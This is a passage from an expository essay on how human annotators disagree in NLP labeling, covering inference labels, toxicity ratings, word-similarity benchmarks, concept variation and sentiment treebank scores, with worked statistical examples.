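This is good evidence against noise that follows a single bell curve, but errors can have other shapes. If most people answer carefully and a few move the slider almost at random, a narrow curve plus a very wide one will predict new ratings better than one curve, even though there is only one real opinion. The researchers guarded against this by removing 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with other people's. That filter catches careless workers, but it would also remove someone who reads sentences in a consistently unusual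 way. The test also treats each pair separately, so it can find two peaks without showing whether the same people would be in the same peak next time.

Some of this variation may come from how the field defines the task. By the usual definition, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount an early dispute in which Zaenen and colleagues wanted precise rules about how much world knowledge an annotator may use, while Manning wanted a task that untrained people would find natural. Manning's side largely prevailed, and later datasets have light guidelines. Stricter rules would probably have produced more agreement, but the labels would then record how well people follow the rules rather than what they ordinarily infer.

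Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, doubled the number of annotators. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items, including 3,113 from two standard inference test sets, SNLI and MNLI. To check quality, they mixed in hidden test items on which more than 95% of 50 annotators had agreed. They could not use inter-annotator agreement for this because they wanted to measure disagreement. For the SNLI and MNLI items, about 40% of applicants failed the entry test. Anyone whose accuracy on the hidden items fell below 75% had to stop annotating.

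The checks also give an estimate of carelessness. Accuracy on them levelled off at about 92%, so people who had passed the tests still missed around 8% of easy items. In one harder item, the premise describes someone gliding through the air at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty annotators chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. Slips at a rate of 8% would produce about eight stray labels out of 100, give or take three. People do make more mistakes on harder items, but the slip rate would have to be about six times as high to explain this split. More plausibly, the annotators disagreed about whether someone gliding under a parachute is "falling to safety".

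For other items, the disagreement among the original five annotators was mostly sampling error, and more annotators resolved it. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original five chose entailment by three votes to two, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. If 7% of people favor entailment, a random five will produce a majority for it about three times in a thousand, so a test set of 10,000 items is bound to include some such cases.

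The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These rates are high partly because Nie and colleagues chose only items on which just three of the original five annotators had agreed. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the complete SNLI test set and 5.1% of the MNLI one.

### Hard sentences and missing information

Perhaps some sentences are hard to reason about. Words such as "no", "every" and "most" change which inferences are valid. "Some dogs bark" entails "some animals bark", but "no dogs bark" does not entail "no animals bark". If annotators find such words difficult, items containing them should have more disagreement and more errors.

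*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) tested this on the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI, using a program that finds logical words and works out their effect. Hypotheses with such words drew somewhat more disagreement, but the type of hypothesis explained only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in disagreement between items. A fuller set of 20 grammatical and logical features explained 5%. Errors, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues defined them, turned up in 40% of the items with such words and 33% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the small overall effect is uncertain, because Choi found that the program's mistakes could account for most of it. Since all the items came from the low-agreement end of the original test sets, logical words could matter more or less in ordinary items.

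Missing information may also cause disagreement. A caption leaves out much of what a photograph shows, and people may fill the gaps differently. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) gave annotators 225 hypotheses twice, first with a caption as the premise and later with the photograph it describes. The same five people judged both versions of each item. Disagreement fell for 63 items and rose for 85, with no clear change overall.

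Annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. It averaged 5.4 for captioned items on which all five agreed and 4.7 for those that split three to two, so people were still fairly sure of their answers on contested items. This fits the idea that they hold different readings and believe them, although people can be confident about a mistake too. The photographs also sometimes changed a person's reason for choosing a label but not the label itself. This happened in 157 of 850 cases among the items where disagreement had changed.

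### Do a person's departures repeat?

None of this shows that the same individuals differ from the rest in the same way each time. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) tests this directly, using judgments of emotional situations. Participants imagined themselves in everyday scenarios, each of which named an emotion. For each scenario, they answered 17 questions on an 11-point scale, including how much effort the situation would require and how responsible they would feel. After quality checks, 41 participants remained, most of whom had rated about 30 scenarios. On average, between three and four people rated each scenario.

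For each person and scenario, the researchers calculated how far the person's answers to the 17 questions departed from the average of the others who had rated it. They then split each person's scenarios at random into two halves, averaged the departures within each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. The correlation was 0.659. When they shuffled the participants' identities, it dropped to −0.016, as expected by chance. The result was the same after they subtracted each person's overall mean, and slightly higher, at 0.691, after they also equalised the spread of each person's answers. A general habit of using high, low or extreme numbers therefore cannot explain the correlation.

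So people's departures do repeat, but a correlation between averages is much higher than one between single answers. If each half contains 15 scenarios, using the formula for the reliability of a mean in reverse gives 0.11 for one scenario. Roughly a tenth of a person's departure on a given scenario would then be part of their lasting profile. The rest could be error or the person's particular view of that scenario. Nobody rated the same scenario twice, so the data cannot distinguish the two.

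The profile is also fairly general. A participant who finds every situation more effortful than other participants do would produce a high correlation without having an unusual view of any one situation. This is a scale habit, b, that applies to one question instead of all of them. It is a real difference between people, but a researcher could remove it by subtracting each person's mean for each question, which would leave c, the personal reading of a particular item.

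Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found a similar contrast between single answers and averages in the labels and explanations that Weber-Genzel and colleagues had collected. They turned each explained label into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removed the part that came from the sentence pair itself. They then trained a classifier to identify which of the four annotators had written it. The classifier was right about 57% of the time from a single explained label, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 by the same annotator, because averaging cancelled out whatever was peculiar to each sentence pair.

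Annotators can be identified partly by how they interpret sentences and partly by how they write. One of the four, for example, chose neutral more often than the rest. The four also differed in how long their explanations were and how often they contained "I" or "might". Two people can interpret a sentence the same way but explain it in recognisably different prose, so the 96% figure overstates how distinctively the four understand sentences.

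A statistical model can separate interpretation from style by leaving the prose out. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a general account of labeling in which an answer depends on the shared meaning of the item, the annotator's own interpretation of it, the item's difficulty, the annotator's general tendencies, and passing conditions such as tiredness. They fitted one version to the second-round judgments of Weber-Genzel and colleagues' four annotators, in which every annotator judged everyone's explained labels. In this version,

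log-odds that a judge accepts a label = constant + item + judge + writer + pair

where the writer is the annotator who gave the label, and the pair term is any extra tendency of a particular judge to accept or reject a particular writer's labels. If everyone is estimating the same truth, most of the variance should belong to the item, since some items confuse everybody. If annotators have different but coherent ways of reading, certain judges should regularly side with certain writers, and the pair variance should be large.

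The estimated variances were 0.94 for the item, 1.16 for the judge, 0.02 for the writer and 0.23 for the pair. A model of this type also has a fixed residual variance of about 3.29, which covers everything the other terms do not. The judge accounts for 21% of the total variance, the item for 17%, the pair for 4% and the writer for less than 1%, which leaves 58% unexplained.

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one, but their figures support this less strongly than they suggest. The largest named share of the variance, the judge's, measures how strict people are in general, which is again a habit rather than a reading of a particular item. The pair share, which is closest to shared interpretation, is only a quarter as large as the item share. In four of the 16 pairs, annotators judged their own labels, so some of the pair variance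 may be loyalty to their own work. Four people are also too few to estimate precisely how people in general vary. Chew and colleagues warn that two annotators may side with each other because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

More tellingly, the researchers also found that the odds of an annotator departing from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, but annotators were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on those items later. We would expect this pattern if people read ambiguous sentences differently and each found their own reading sensible. The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the labels themselves, so a link with departures from the consensus was to be expected.

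### A group average is still an average

Differences between groups of annotators are easier to find than individual ones, because a survey can ask people for their age or gender. They also suggest a simple remedy, which is to replace one gold label with one for each group. The rating equation shows the limit of this. An annotator's difference on an item, c(i, j), has two parts:

c(i, j) = g(i, group of *j*) + d(i, j)

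Here g is the departure the group shares on item *i*, and d is how far annotator *j* differs from the rest of the group. Averaging within the group keeps g and cancels d, just as averaging over everybody cancels c.

Suppose women rate a comment's toxicity at 3.5 on average and men at 2.5, and ratings within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. In a survey of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the difference would be about 15 times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. Yet gender would account for only 10% of the variance, and a randomly chosen man would rate the comment higher than a randomly chosen woman about 32% of the time. Predicting each person's rating from their group's average would give a typical error of 1.50, compared with 1.58 using the overall average.

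The ecological fallacy, which Robinson described in 1950, is treating a fact about a group as a fact about its members. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which white annotators were, on average, more likely to label African-American English as toxic, which does not mean that every white annotator is.

They then tested how much group membership adds to predictions about individuals, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators, about 22 each. The basic model passed each comment through a shared language model and then through a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. A second model added a layer for each demographic group, based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same extra layers, but with annotators assigned to groups at random, to check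 whether any improvement came only from the model's larger size.

Adding demographics did not significantly change the model's scores for any group. For women, the basic model scored 62.23 on a measure of accuracy out of 100, the model with gender layers 62.25, and the model with random groups 62.41. For men, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that a person's own labels already reflect any influence of their group, as well as their attitudes, values and other traits. They leave open the possibility that group membership helps when nothing else is known about a person, and that combinations such as gender with education may matter more than either alone. The language model was also small by later standards.

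*Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a similar pattern for larger models. Training them on annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of individual ratings, but training them on individuals' own annotations improved those predictions by a relatively large margin.

Other researchers do find group effects. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) looked for them in polarised comments, where annotators' ratings form more than one peak. With a single peak, the share of annotators would keep falling on either side of the most popular rating. The paper therefore measures polarisation as the largest rise between neighbouring ratings, moving away from the most popular one, divided by the share of annotators who chose the most popular one. If 40%, 10%, 5%, 15% and 30% of annotators choose the ratings 1 to 5, the largest rise is 15 points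 and polarisation is 15/40, or 0.375.

If a hidden group explains the polarisation, its members should agree among themselves. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore searched each comment for any set of at least three annotators with a polarisation of zero, whether or not they shared a known characteristic. In two datasets with about five annotators per comment, some comments had no such set. The researchers call this "inherent polarization", which no division of the available annotators can explain. In two datasets with at least 70 annotators per comment, every comment had such a set.

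This does not prove that some disagreements are purely individual, because the result depends heavily on the number of annotators. If five people answer 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, every set of three or more of those answers has some polarisation. But on a five-point scale, any 11 answers must include three identical ones, which have no polarisation. With 70 annotators, the search is therefore certain to succeed whatever people think. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also name the shortage of annotators as a likely cause. Their estimates of polarisation became steadier as they added annotators, with little improvement beyond 20 per comment, so they recommend about that many, while most datasets have between three and five.

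They also compared polarisation within known groups to polarisation within random groups of the same size, and found significant effects of ethnicity in three of the four datasets and of gender in at least two. In the datasets with many annotators, these effects were at most 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1. The direction of the effects is hard to interpret because the published formula gives a positive score to groups that are more divided internally, but according to the accompanying explanation those groups should score negative.

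Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos warn that averaging ratings across a dataset can hide strong differences between groups. If women find only the first of two comments toxic and men find only the second toxic, the groups differ on each comment. But when the comments are combined, both groups have the same mixture of high and low ratings, so their averages don't show the difference.

### Where the results conflict

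The findings on groups are compatible because a difference between group averages can be real but far too small to predict what one member will say, as in the toxicity example. An annotator's past labels also reflect their background, so demographics add little once those labels are known.

The findings on error are harder to reconcile. Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators changed 27% of their inference labels in two weeks, whereas Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators rejected only 11% of their explained labels after a month or more. The second group had more training and had thought about each answer long enough to explain it, which must account for some of the gap. But the tasks also differed. The first group had to choose a label again over the alternatives, while the second only had to judge whether it was reasonable, and could find another label reasonable too. Two of the annotators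 in the newspaper example accepted both neutral and contradiction. An annotator who accepts both could easily switch between them without making a mistake either time.

If this is right, much of the inconsistency that looks like error comes from individual people finding the same item ambiguous. The 77% figure would then be too high an estimate of error in Abercrombie and colleagues' data, though still a fair estimate of how much of the disagreement is unstable. Whatever causes the inconsistency, a model predicting one person's next answer can be only as accurate as that person's consistency allows.

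No study has measured well the stable, personal view that someone has of a particular item. Abercrombie and colleagues had repeated answers from only 16 people, the study of emotional situations had none, and the 5,002 annotators in the toxicity data labeled different sets of comments. If 40 people of known background each labeled the same 200 items twice, researchers could estimate error, group differences and individual differences together. The 16,000 answers would cost about $800 at the rate Nie and colleagues paid, which was up to 50 cents for ten items.

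## Do word-similarity ratings describe one shared meaning?

Of the three forms of gold standard, average similarity ratings come closest to a direct record of what words mean. Researchers ask people how alike two words are, average the answers, and test whether a program ranks the word pairs in the same order. The programs represent each word as a vector learned from large amounts of text, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. A program's similarity for two words is usually the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

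A cosine of 0.55 and a mean rating of 9.4 are on different scales, so researchers compare only the two orders. The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The score is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 if one order reverses the other. Here are six pairs with their mean ratings from *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014), next to similarities from an invented model:

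| Pair | Mean rating | Rank | Model's similarity | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| student, pupil | 9.40 | 1 | 0.55 | 2 | 1 |
| attention, awareness | 8.73 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 | 1 |
| win, dominate | 5.68 | 3 | 0.35 | 5 | 4 |
| leave, enter | 1.38 | 4 | 0.60 | 1 | 9 |
| smart, dumb | 0.60 | 5 | 0.45 | 4 | 1 |
| dirty, narrow | 0.30 | 6 | 0.10 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/210, or 0.54. The model's worst mistake is ranking "leave" and "enter" first. Real models often make this kind of mistake because opposites appear in the same contexts.

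### Similar or merely related?

By 2014 the most common test of this kind was probably WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that Finkelstein and colleagues published in 2001. Raters scored each pair from 0 to 10. The instructions asked for similarity but told raters to count opposites as similar, and many people seem to have rated how strongly the words were associated. "Coffee" and "cup" were rated more similar than "car" and "train".

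Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 to separate similarity from association. They recruited 500 Americans through Mechanical Turk, and each rated 119 of the 999 word pairs on a slider, which gave about 50 ratings per pair. In the instructions, they contrasted near-synonyms, such as "alligator" and "crocodile", with words that are only related, such as "car" and "crash". They also told raters, "There is no right answer to these questions."

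The wording of the instructions strongly affected the ratings. When another 100 people rated the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex instructions, the mean rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. For pairs that earlier researchers had classed as related but not similar, the old and new means correlated at only 0.38. Mean ratings therefore depend on the question raters are asked, and another reasonable question can produce a different ranking of the pairs.

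Two people's ratings correlated on average at 0.61 for WordSim-353 and 0.67 for SimLex-999. For SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues dropped 99 of their 500 raters, most because their answers agreed poorly with everyone else's. Filtering by agreement removes unusual raters along with careless ones, so the published means come from a more uniform group than the one they recruited.

### How high can a model score?

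Researchers commonly treat agreement between people as the ceiling for a model. By this standard, models had already passed the ceiling on WordSim-353, where the best neural model scored 0.713 and agreement was 0.61. On SimLex-999, the best score was 0.414, well below the agreement of 0.67, and Hill and colleagues concluded that models had plenty of room to improve.

But 0.67 is how well one person matches another, and the test compares the model with an average. Suppose each rater's scores combine a component that all raters share with a remainder of their own. If two raters correlate at 0.67, the shared component accounts for 67% of the variance in one rater's scores. The formula for the reliability of a mean, which psychologists call the Spearman–Brown formula, then gives the mean of 50 raters a reliability of

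50 × 0.67 / (1 + 49 × 0.67) = 33.5 / 33.83 = 0.99

With the roughly 40 raters per pair left after the exclusions, the result is still 0.99. A correlation is the square root of a share of variance, so one rater should correlate with this average at about √0.67, or 0.82. A model that reproduced the shared component perfectly would correlate with the average at √0.99, or about 0.995.

| Comparison | Expected correlation |
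|---|---|
| One person with another person | 0.67 |
| One person with the mean of 50 | 0.82 |
| A perfect model of the shared component with the mean of 50 | 0.995 |

A model that scores 0.9 on SimLex-999 would match the average ratings more closely than a typical rater, and a model close to 0.995 would score higher than every rater whose answers reflect any personal views or carelessness. Neither model would have a better command of English than the raters. Raters lose points for their own views as well as their mistakes, while a model trained on text from millions of writers has mostly averaged both away.

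The Spearman–Brown formula was not designed for rank correlations, so these figures are approximate. *Multi-SimLex* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) provides a check on the formula. It covers 1,888 pairs in each of 12 languages, with at least ten raters per language. The 13 English raters correlated with each other at 0.698, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.82 between one rater and the mean of the other twelve. The actual figure was 0.794. Hill and colleagues made the same comparison for WordSim-353 and got 0.756, so the model that had apparently surpassed people with a score of 0.713 was still slightly worse than one person at matching the average. For SimLex-999 they kept 0.67 as the ceiling.

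Vulić and colleagues argue that comparing one rater with the rest gives a better upper bound. This comparison is a fairer benchmark of how a typical person performs, but a model can score higher.

Their procedure also raised agreement. Raters could consult dictionaries and thesauruses. After the first round, the researchers asked each rater to reconsider any score at least 1.5 points from the other raters' mean on a scale from 0 to 6. People who redo only their most unusual scores will tend to move closer to everyone else, even if their second answers are as haphazard as their first. Finally, the researchers dropped the raters who agreed least with the others. Even then, no pair in the English, Spanish, Kiswahili or Welsh data had scores that were all 1 or 2, all 2 or 3, or all 3 or 4, and raters were unanimous only near the ends of the scale.

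If we take the agreement of 0.67 at face value, about a third of the variance in one person's ratings is not shared with other raters. That third is a mixture of error and the personal readings called c earlier. It can't come from a tendency to rate everything high or low, because such a tendency does not affect a correlation.

### A pair rated both 10 and 1

Some of that third looks like a real difference in what people consider when they compare words. Sakaizawa and Komachi (2017), in *Construction of a Japanese Word Similarity Dataset*, collected ten ratings for each of 4,851 pairs. One annotator rated the Japanese words for "fast" and "early" 10, and another rated them 1. The words are close in meaning when they describe time, but "early" has nothing to do with speed. A verb for pleading and a verb for asking got a 9 from one annotator and a 2 from another. Sakaizawa and Komachi suggest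 that some people compared the acts, which are much the same, while others compared the strength of feeling.

The same dataset also contains errors. Annotators were supposed to give a 10 to two spellings of the same word, but one gave a 0 to two spellings of a word meaning "slogan". Someone looking only at the ratings can't distinguish a mistaken 0 like this from a considered rating of 1.

A badly designed task can also produce disagreement. Avraham and Goldberg (2016), in *Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation by Redesigning Annotation Task*, argue that many of the comparisons behind a similarity score make no sense. In SimLex-999, "winter" and "summer" have a mean rating of 2.38, and "smart" and "dumb" have about 0.6. Both are pairs of opposites, and nobody has a good reason to call one pair more similar than the other, but a model loses points for ranking them in the opposite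 order. It's just as hard to say whether "cat" is closer to "pet" than "winter" is to "season". Avraham and Goldberg add that numerical scales introduce their own biases, and that the usual score gives the same weight to a ranking supported by 90% of annotators as to one supported by 51%.

In their redesign, annotators rank a few candidates that all have the same kind of relation to one target word. For "singer", the candidates might be "musician", "performer", "artist" and "person", all broader categories. Words related in other ways, such as "song", go to the bottom of the ranking automatically, as do unrelated words such as "laptop". If a share R of annotators prefer one candidate to another, that comparison has a weight of |2R − 1|. A model's score is the total weight of the comparisons where its ranking matches the majority's, divided by the total weight of all comparisons.

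Suppose 90% of annotators rank "performer" above "person", and 51% rank "musician" above "performer". The weights are 0.8 and 0.02. A model that gets only the first comparison right scores 0.8/0.82, or 0.98, and a model that gets only the second right scores 0.02.

Avraham and Goldberg tried this on Hebrew nouns, with 18 to 20 annotators for each target word. Agreement was 0.65 for broader categories and 0.66 for words of the same category, such as two kinds of animal, compared with 0.61 for the nouns in SimLex-999. The gain is probably larger than it looks, since SimLex-999 includes unrelated pairs, which nearly everyone ranks low, and the new task had none. But much of the disagreement remained, even though they had again excluded the annotators who agreed least with the rest.

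The new score is a better measure of the ranking that people share, but it doesn't capture where their rankings differ, because an even split has a weight of zero. If half the annotators firmly believe that a singer is closer to a musician and the other half firmly believe it is closer to a performer, a model can choose either without affecting its score.

### How many concepts of a finch?

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether unusual answers are stable in a study of 1,799 online workers. Half of them judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each worker compared one target, such as "finch", with 36 pairs of other animals or politicians, choosing, for example, whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Workers answered every question twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

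Marti and colleagues then sorted the people who had judged each word into clusters with similar answers, without fixing the number of clusters beforehand. They used a Chinese restaurant process, which adds people one at a time, like diners choosing tables. If n people are already seated, the next person has a prior probability of x/(n + 1) of joining a cluster of x people and 1/(n + 1) of starting a new one. This prior favors a few large clusters, but the answers can outweigh it. The model assumes that two members of a cluster agree on 88% of questions, as often as people agreed with themselves, so a group that disagrees with the others on far more than 12% of questions will usually form its own cluster.

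A sample will miss some of the rarer clusters, so the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest. In its basic version,

total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where S is the number of clusters found among n people, f₁ is the number of clusters with one member and f₂ the number with two. If 90 people form eight clusters, of which three have one member and two have two, the estimate is 8 + 0.99 × 9/4, or about 10. Many single-member clusters suggest that further sampling would turn up more.

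In the samples, the method found between 5 and 13 clusters for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The ecological estimates for the population reached about 50. Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinguishable variants of meaning. The chance that two random people belong to the same cluster was between 14% and 70% for animals and between 13% and 33% for politicians.

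The evidence that people differ in stable ways is stronger than the evidence for the number of variants. People gave both answers to a question in a single session, so memory may have made them look more consistent than they are, and the model would then count some noise as differences in meaning. Someone who answered carelessly would probably end up alone in a cluster, and the species formula counts single-member clusters as evidence of undiscovered meanings. The method would also divide people into clusters even if they varied along a continuous range. On the other hand, 36 questions about ten animals can't reveal every difference, so Marti and colleagues think their count is too low.

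They also report that agreement between people averages 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across words, and infer that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a share p of people choose the first of two options, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. A figure of 33% therefore can't be a simple rate of agreement. The 50% must be on some other scale too, so it isn't directly comparable with the 88%.

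In a second experiment with a different task, the researchers asked 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and found similar numbers of clusters. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people who disagreed may have the same idea of a seal but different ideas of what counts as graceful.

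In the first experiment, participants had also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. They typically guessed about two thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave.

People can disagree about whether a descriptive word applies because the thing described is a borderline case or because they use the word differently. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025). They had 253 people adjust cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, then had 684 others rate the faces. Raters disagreed more about whether a face was positive or negative overall when the face was ambiguous. But their ratings of how happy a face was varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. This suggests that people differ over how much "happy" covers, though most faces had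 only about ten ratings.

### A habit that carries over to new words

The clusters do not explain what people disagree about. Presumably everyone in the finch study could pick out the same bird, but they disagreed about which of its properties matter. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, proposed that some people mainly compare things by category, while others give more weight to where things occur and what they occur with.

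They tested whether this preference carries over from one kind of word to another. Eighty people judged both animals and artefacts, in either order. One question was whether a train is more similar to a motorcycle, another vehicle, or to a platform, where people find trains. Those who preferred categories for animals also tended to prefer them for artefacts, with a correlation of 0.33, so one preference predicts about 11% of the variance in the other.

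This link is modest, but it affects how we should interpret the ratings. A preference for categories raises a person's rating for "train" and "motorcycle" and lowers the same person's rating for "train" and "platform", so it belongs to c and is not a scale habit. A researcher could use it to predict how someone will rate words they have not yet seen. The SimLex instructions discourage this variation by telling everyone that a car and a crash are different types of thing and therefore not very similar. Some of the higher agreement on SimLex-999 may come from telling people which kind of similarity to use.

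Such differences may affect communication, but the evidence is weak. Duan and Lupyan had 48 people write three one-word cues for each of 20 words, such as "dog", "rope" and "walk" for "leash", and had 154 others guess the words. Guesses were more likely to be correct when the two people had similar preferences. However, the confidence interval for this effect just reached zero, and only preferences measured on artefacts predicted success, even though half of the words named animals. The guessers also couldn't ask questions, which is how people usually clear up misunderstandings in conversation.

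### A separate model for each person

Ratings take time to collect, but individual differences in word meaning can also be studied using text that people have already written. In *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings Through the Construction of Individualized Models*, Johns (2024) collected the comments of 500 prolific Reddit users, who had each written between 3.8 and 32.3 million words. Johns built a separate model for each user by counting which words occurred near each other in that user's comments, and compared each word's meaning across users. The meanings varied considerably, and the variation was partly related to how concrete a word is, how many kinds of context it appears in, and social aspects of its use.

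Two such models may differ even if the people behind them understand words the same way. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, point out that Reddit users choose their topics and adapt to their audience. Someone who writes mostly about cooking will use "stock" differently from someone who writes about investing, though both probably know both senses.

Durstewitz and Buehler instead asked 125 people to define the same nine concepts, including "plant", "jacket" and "game", in 100 to 150 characters. The participants also chose which of two descriptions better matched their own understanding of a concept, such as a tall oak in a wild forest or a small potted orchid for "plant". A language model turned the definitions and descriptions into vectors, and the researchers predicted that each participant would choose the description closer to their definition.

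Predictions from a participant's own definition were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for predictions from another participant's definition and 50% for guessing. The 2.4-percentage-point difference between participants' own definitions and other participants' is probably real (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 4.0), but the researchers had not planned this comparison before they collected the data. Another participant's definition still beat guessing by 10.6 points, which is most of the 13-point advantage of a participant's own definition.

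Another result from the study looks much more favorable to individual meaning. For each concept, between 65% and 73% of the variance in the distance between two people's definitions was explained by who the two people were. Some participants' definitions were far from everyone else's. An unusual concept of a jacket would have this effect, but so would an awkwardly written definition, and about 81% of the participants were not native speakers of English. Nobody defined the same concept twice, so the study can't show whether a participant's definition would be just as unusual on another day.

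Noise has also limited other attempts to measure one person's meanings. *Centroid analysis* (Petrenco and Günther, 2026) estimates a concept by averaging the positions, in an existing vector space, of the words people produce in response to it. The method can be applied to a group or to one person, but according to Durstewitz and Buehler, its estimates for individuals were much less accurate than those for groups.

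### Why the average of 500 people wins

If averages are so much more accurate, individual differences may be mostly noise, and the gold standard may be right to remove them. The best evidence for this view comes from Johns's own work on Reddit. *Grounding Computational Models of Language in the Social Environment* averaged the word similarities from 500 individual models and compared the result with published similarity data. On every dataset tested, the average fitted better than the best individual model. Averaging even a few users helped a great deal, and averaging all of them gave the best fit.

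This is strong evidence that a shared meaning exists. If the 500 users' meanings had nothing in common, averaging their models would have produced nearly meaningless values that didn't match other people's ratings. The ratings and the Reddit comments are also very different kinds of evidence, so their agreement is hard to attribute to a quirk of one method.

Averaging the users' models, like averaging ratings, cancels real differences between people along with errors. Some users' models depart from the shared meaning because a few million words are too few to estimate the meaning of a rare word, and others because the user uses the word differently. The published ratings are also averages, so the averaged model would have matched them best whether the differences between users were errors or settled habits of speech.

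An average of many people's ratings can be the best guess at each person's ratings without matching anyone's. Suppose each person's ratings have a variance of 1 and two people's ratings correlate at 0.67. The squared difference is then 0.33 on average between one person's ratings and the shared component, and 0.66 between two people's ratings. The average therefore predicts a stranger's ratings better than another person's ratings do, but adding more raters to it does not remove the 0.33. Marti and colleagues credit Tucker and Messick with a similar observation in 1963, that the theoretical average person may not resemble any actual participant.

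To find out how much of the remainder is personal, a researcher would have to check whether each Reddit user's model predicts how that user's own ratings differ from the mean. The average of all the models can't predict those differences.

Durstewitz and Buehler's published counts allow a rough version of this comparison. Always predicting the description that most participants chose would have been right 72% of the time, compared with 63% for predictions from the 150-character definition each person wrote of the concept. But when participants saw some of the questions again, they repeated their own choice 89% of the time. Memory explains some of that consistency, since the repeats came in the same session. The rest of the gap between 72% and 89% consists of choices that people repeated even though most others had chosen differently.

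## Whose reading does a sentiment label record?

A word pair such as "train" and "platform" has no author, so a similarity rating can only reflect the people who give it. But somebody wrote every review and tweet in a sentiment test, usually to express something. A label such as "positive" might describe what the writer felt or meant. It might instead describe how one particular reader took the text, or how a typical reader would take it, and all three can differ for the same sentence.

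### Three ratings on a slider

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is an early and detailed example of how researchers build sentiment labels. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) took 11,855 sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes. They wanted to train models to work out a sentence's sentiment from its parts, so they used a program to divide the sentences into 215,154 nested phrases, such as "surprisingly funny" within "Dark and disturbing, but also surprisingly funny." Three crowd workers rated each phrase on a 25-position slider that ran from "very negative" to "very positive" and started at neutral. The workers saw phrases from different sentences in random order, so that the rest of a sentence would not influence their ratings.

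Socher and colleagues told workers that the task was "highly subjective" and that the researchers generally had no right answer in mind (the instructions are reproduced in their *Supplementary Material*). They then averaged each phrase's ratings into one score from 0 to 1 and divided the scores into five classes. "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" scored 0.93 and counts as very positive. "Light, cute and forgettable" scored 0.6, close to neutral.

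These labels replaced an older set that came from the writers. Rotten Tomatoes marks each review as "fresh" or "rotten", and earlier researchers had labelled sentences from fresh reviews "positive". One such sentence was "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine." The critic had given the film three stars out of five, so the old label fairly reflected the critic's verdict on the film but described the sentence poorly. Socher and colleagues note that their own labels record the sentiment readers perceive.

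### How a split becomes "neutral"

Suppose the five classes are equal bands, so that neutral runs from 0.4 to 0.6. On the slider, position 5 is "negative", 13 is "neutral", 17 is "somewhat positive" and 21 is "positive". Here are five invented sets of ratings:

| Three ratings | Mean | Score from 0 to 1 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13 | 13.0 | 0.50 | neutral |
| 5, 13, 21 | 13.0 | 0.50 | neutral |
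| 5, 17, 17 | 13.0 | 0.50 | neutral |
| 13, 17, 17 | 15.7 | 0.61 | positive |
| 5, 21, 21 | 15.7 | 0.61 | positive |

The first three sentences have the same gold label, but only the first struck every reader as neutral. Two of the three readers found the third sentence somewhat positive, so a majority vote would have labeled it positive. The last two sentences have the same score, although one reader found the last one plainly negative.

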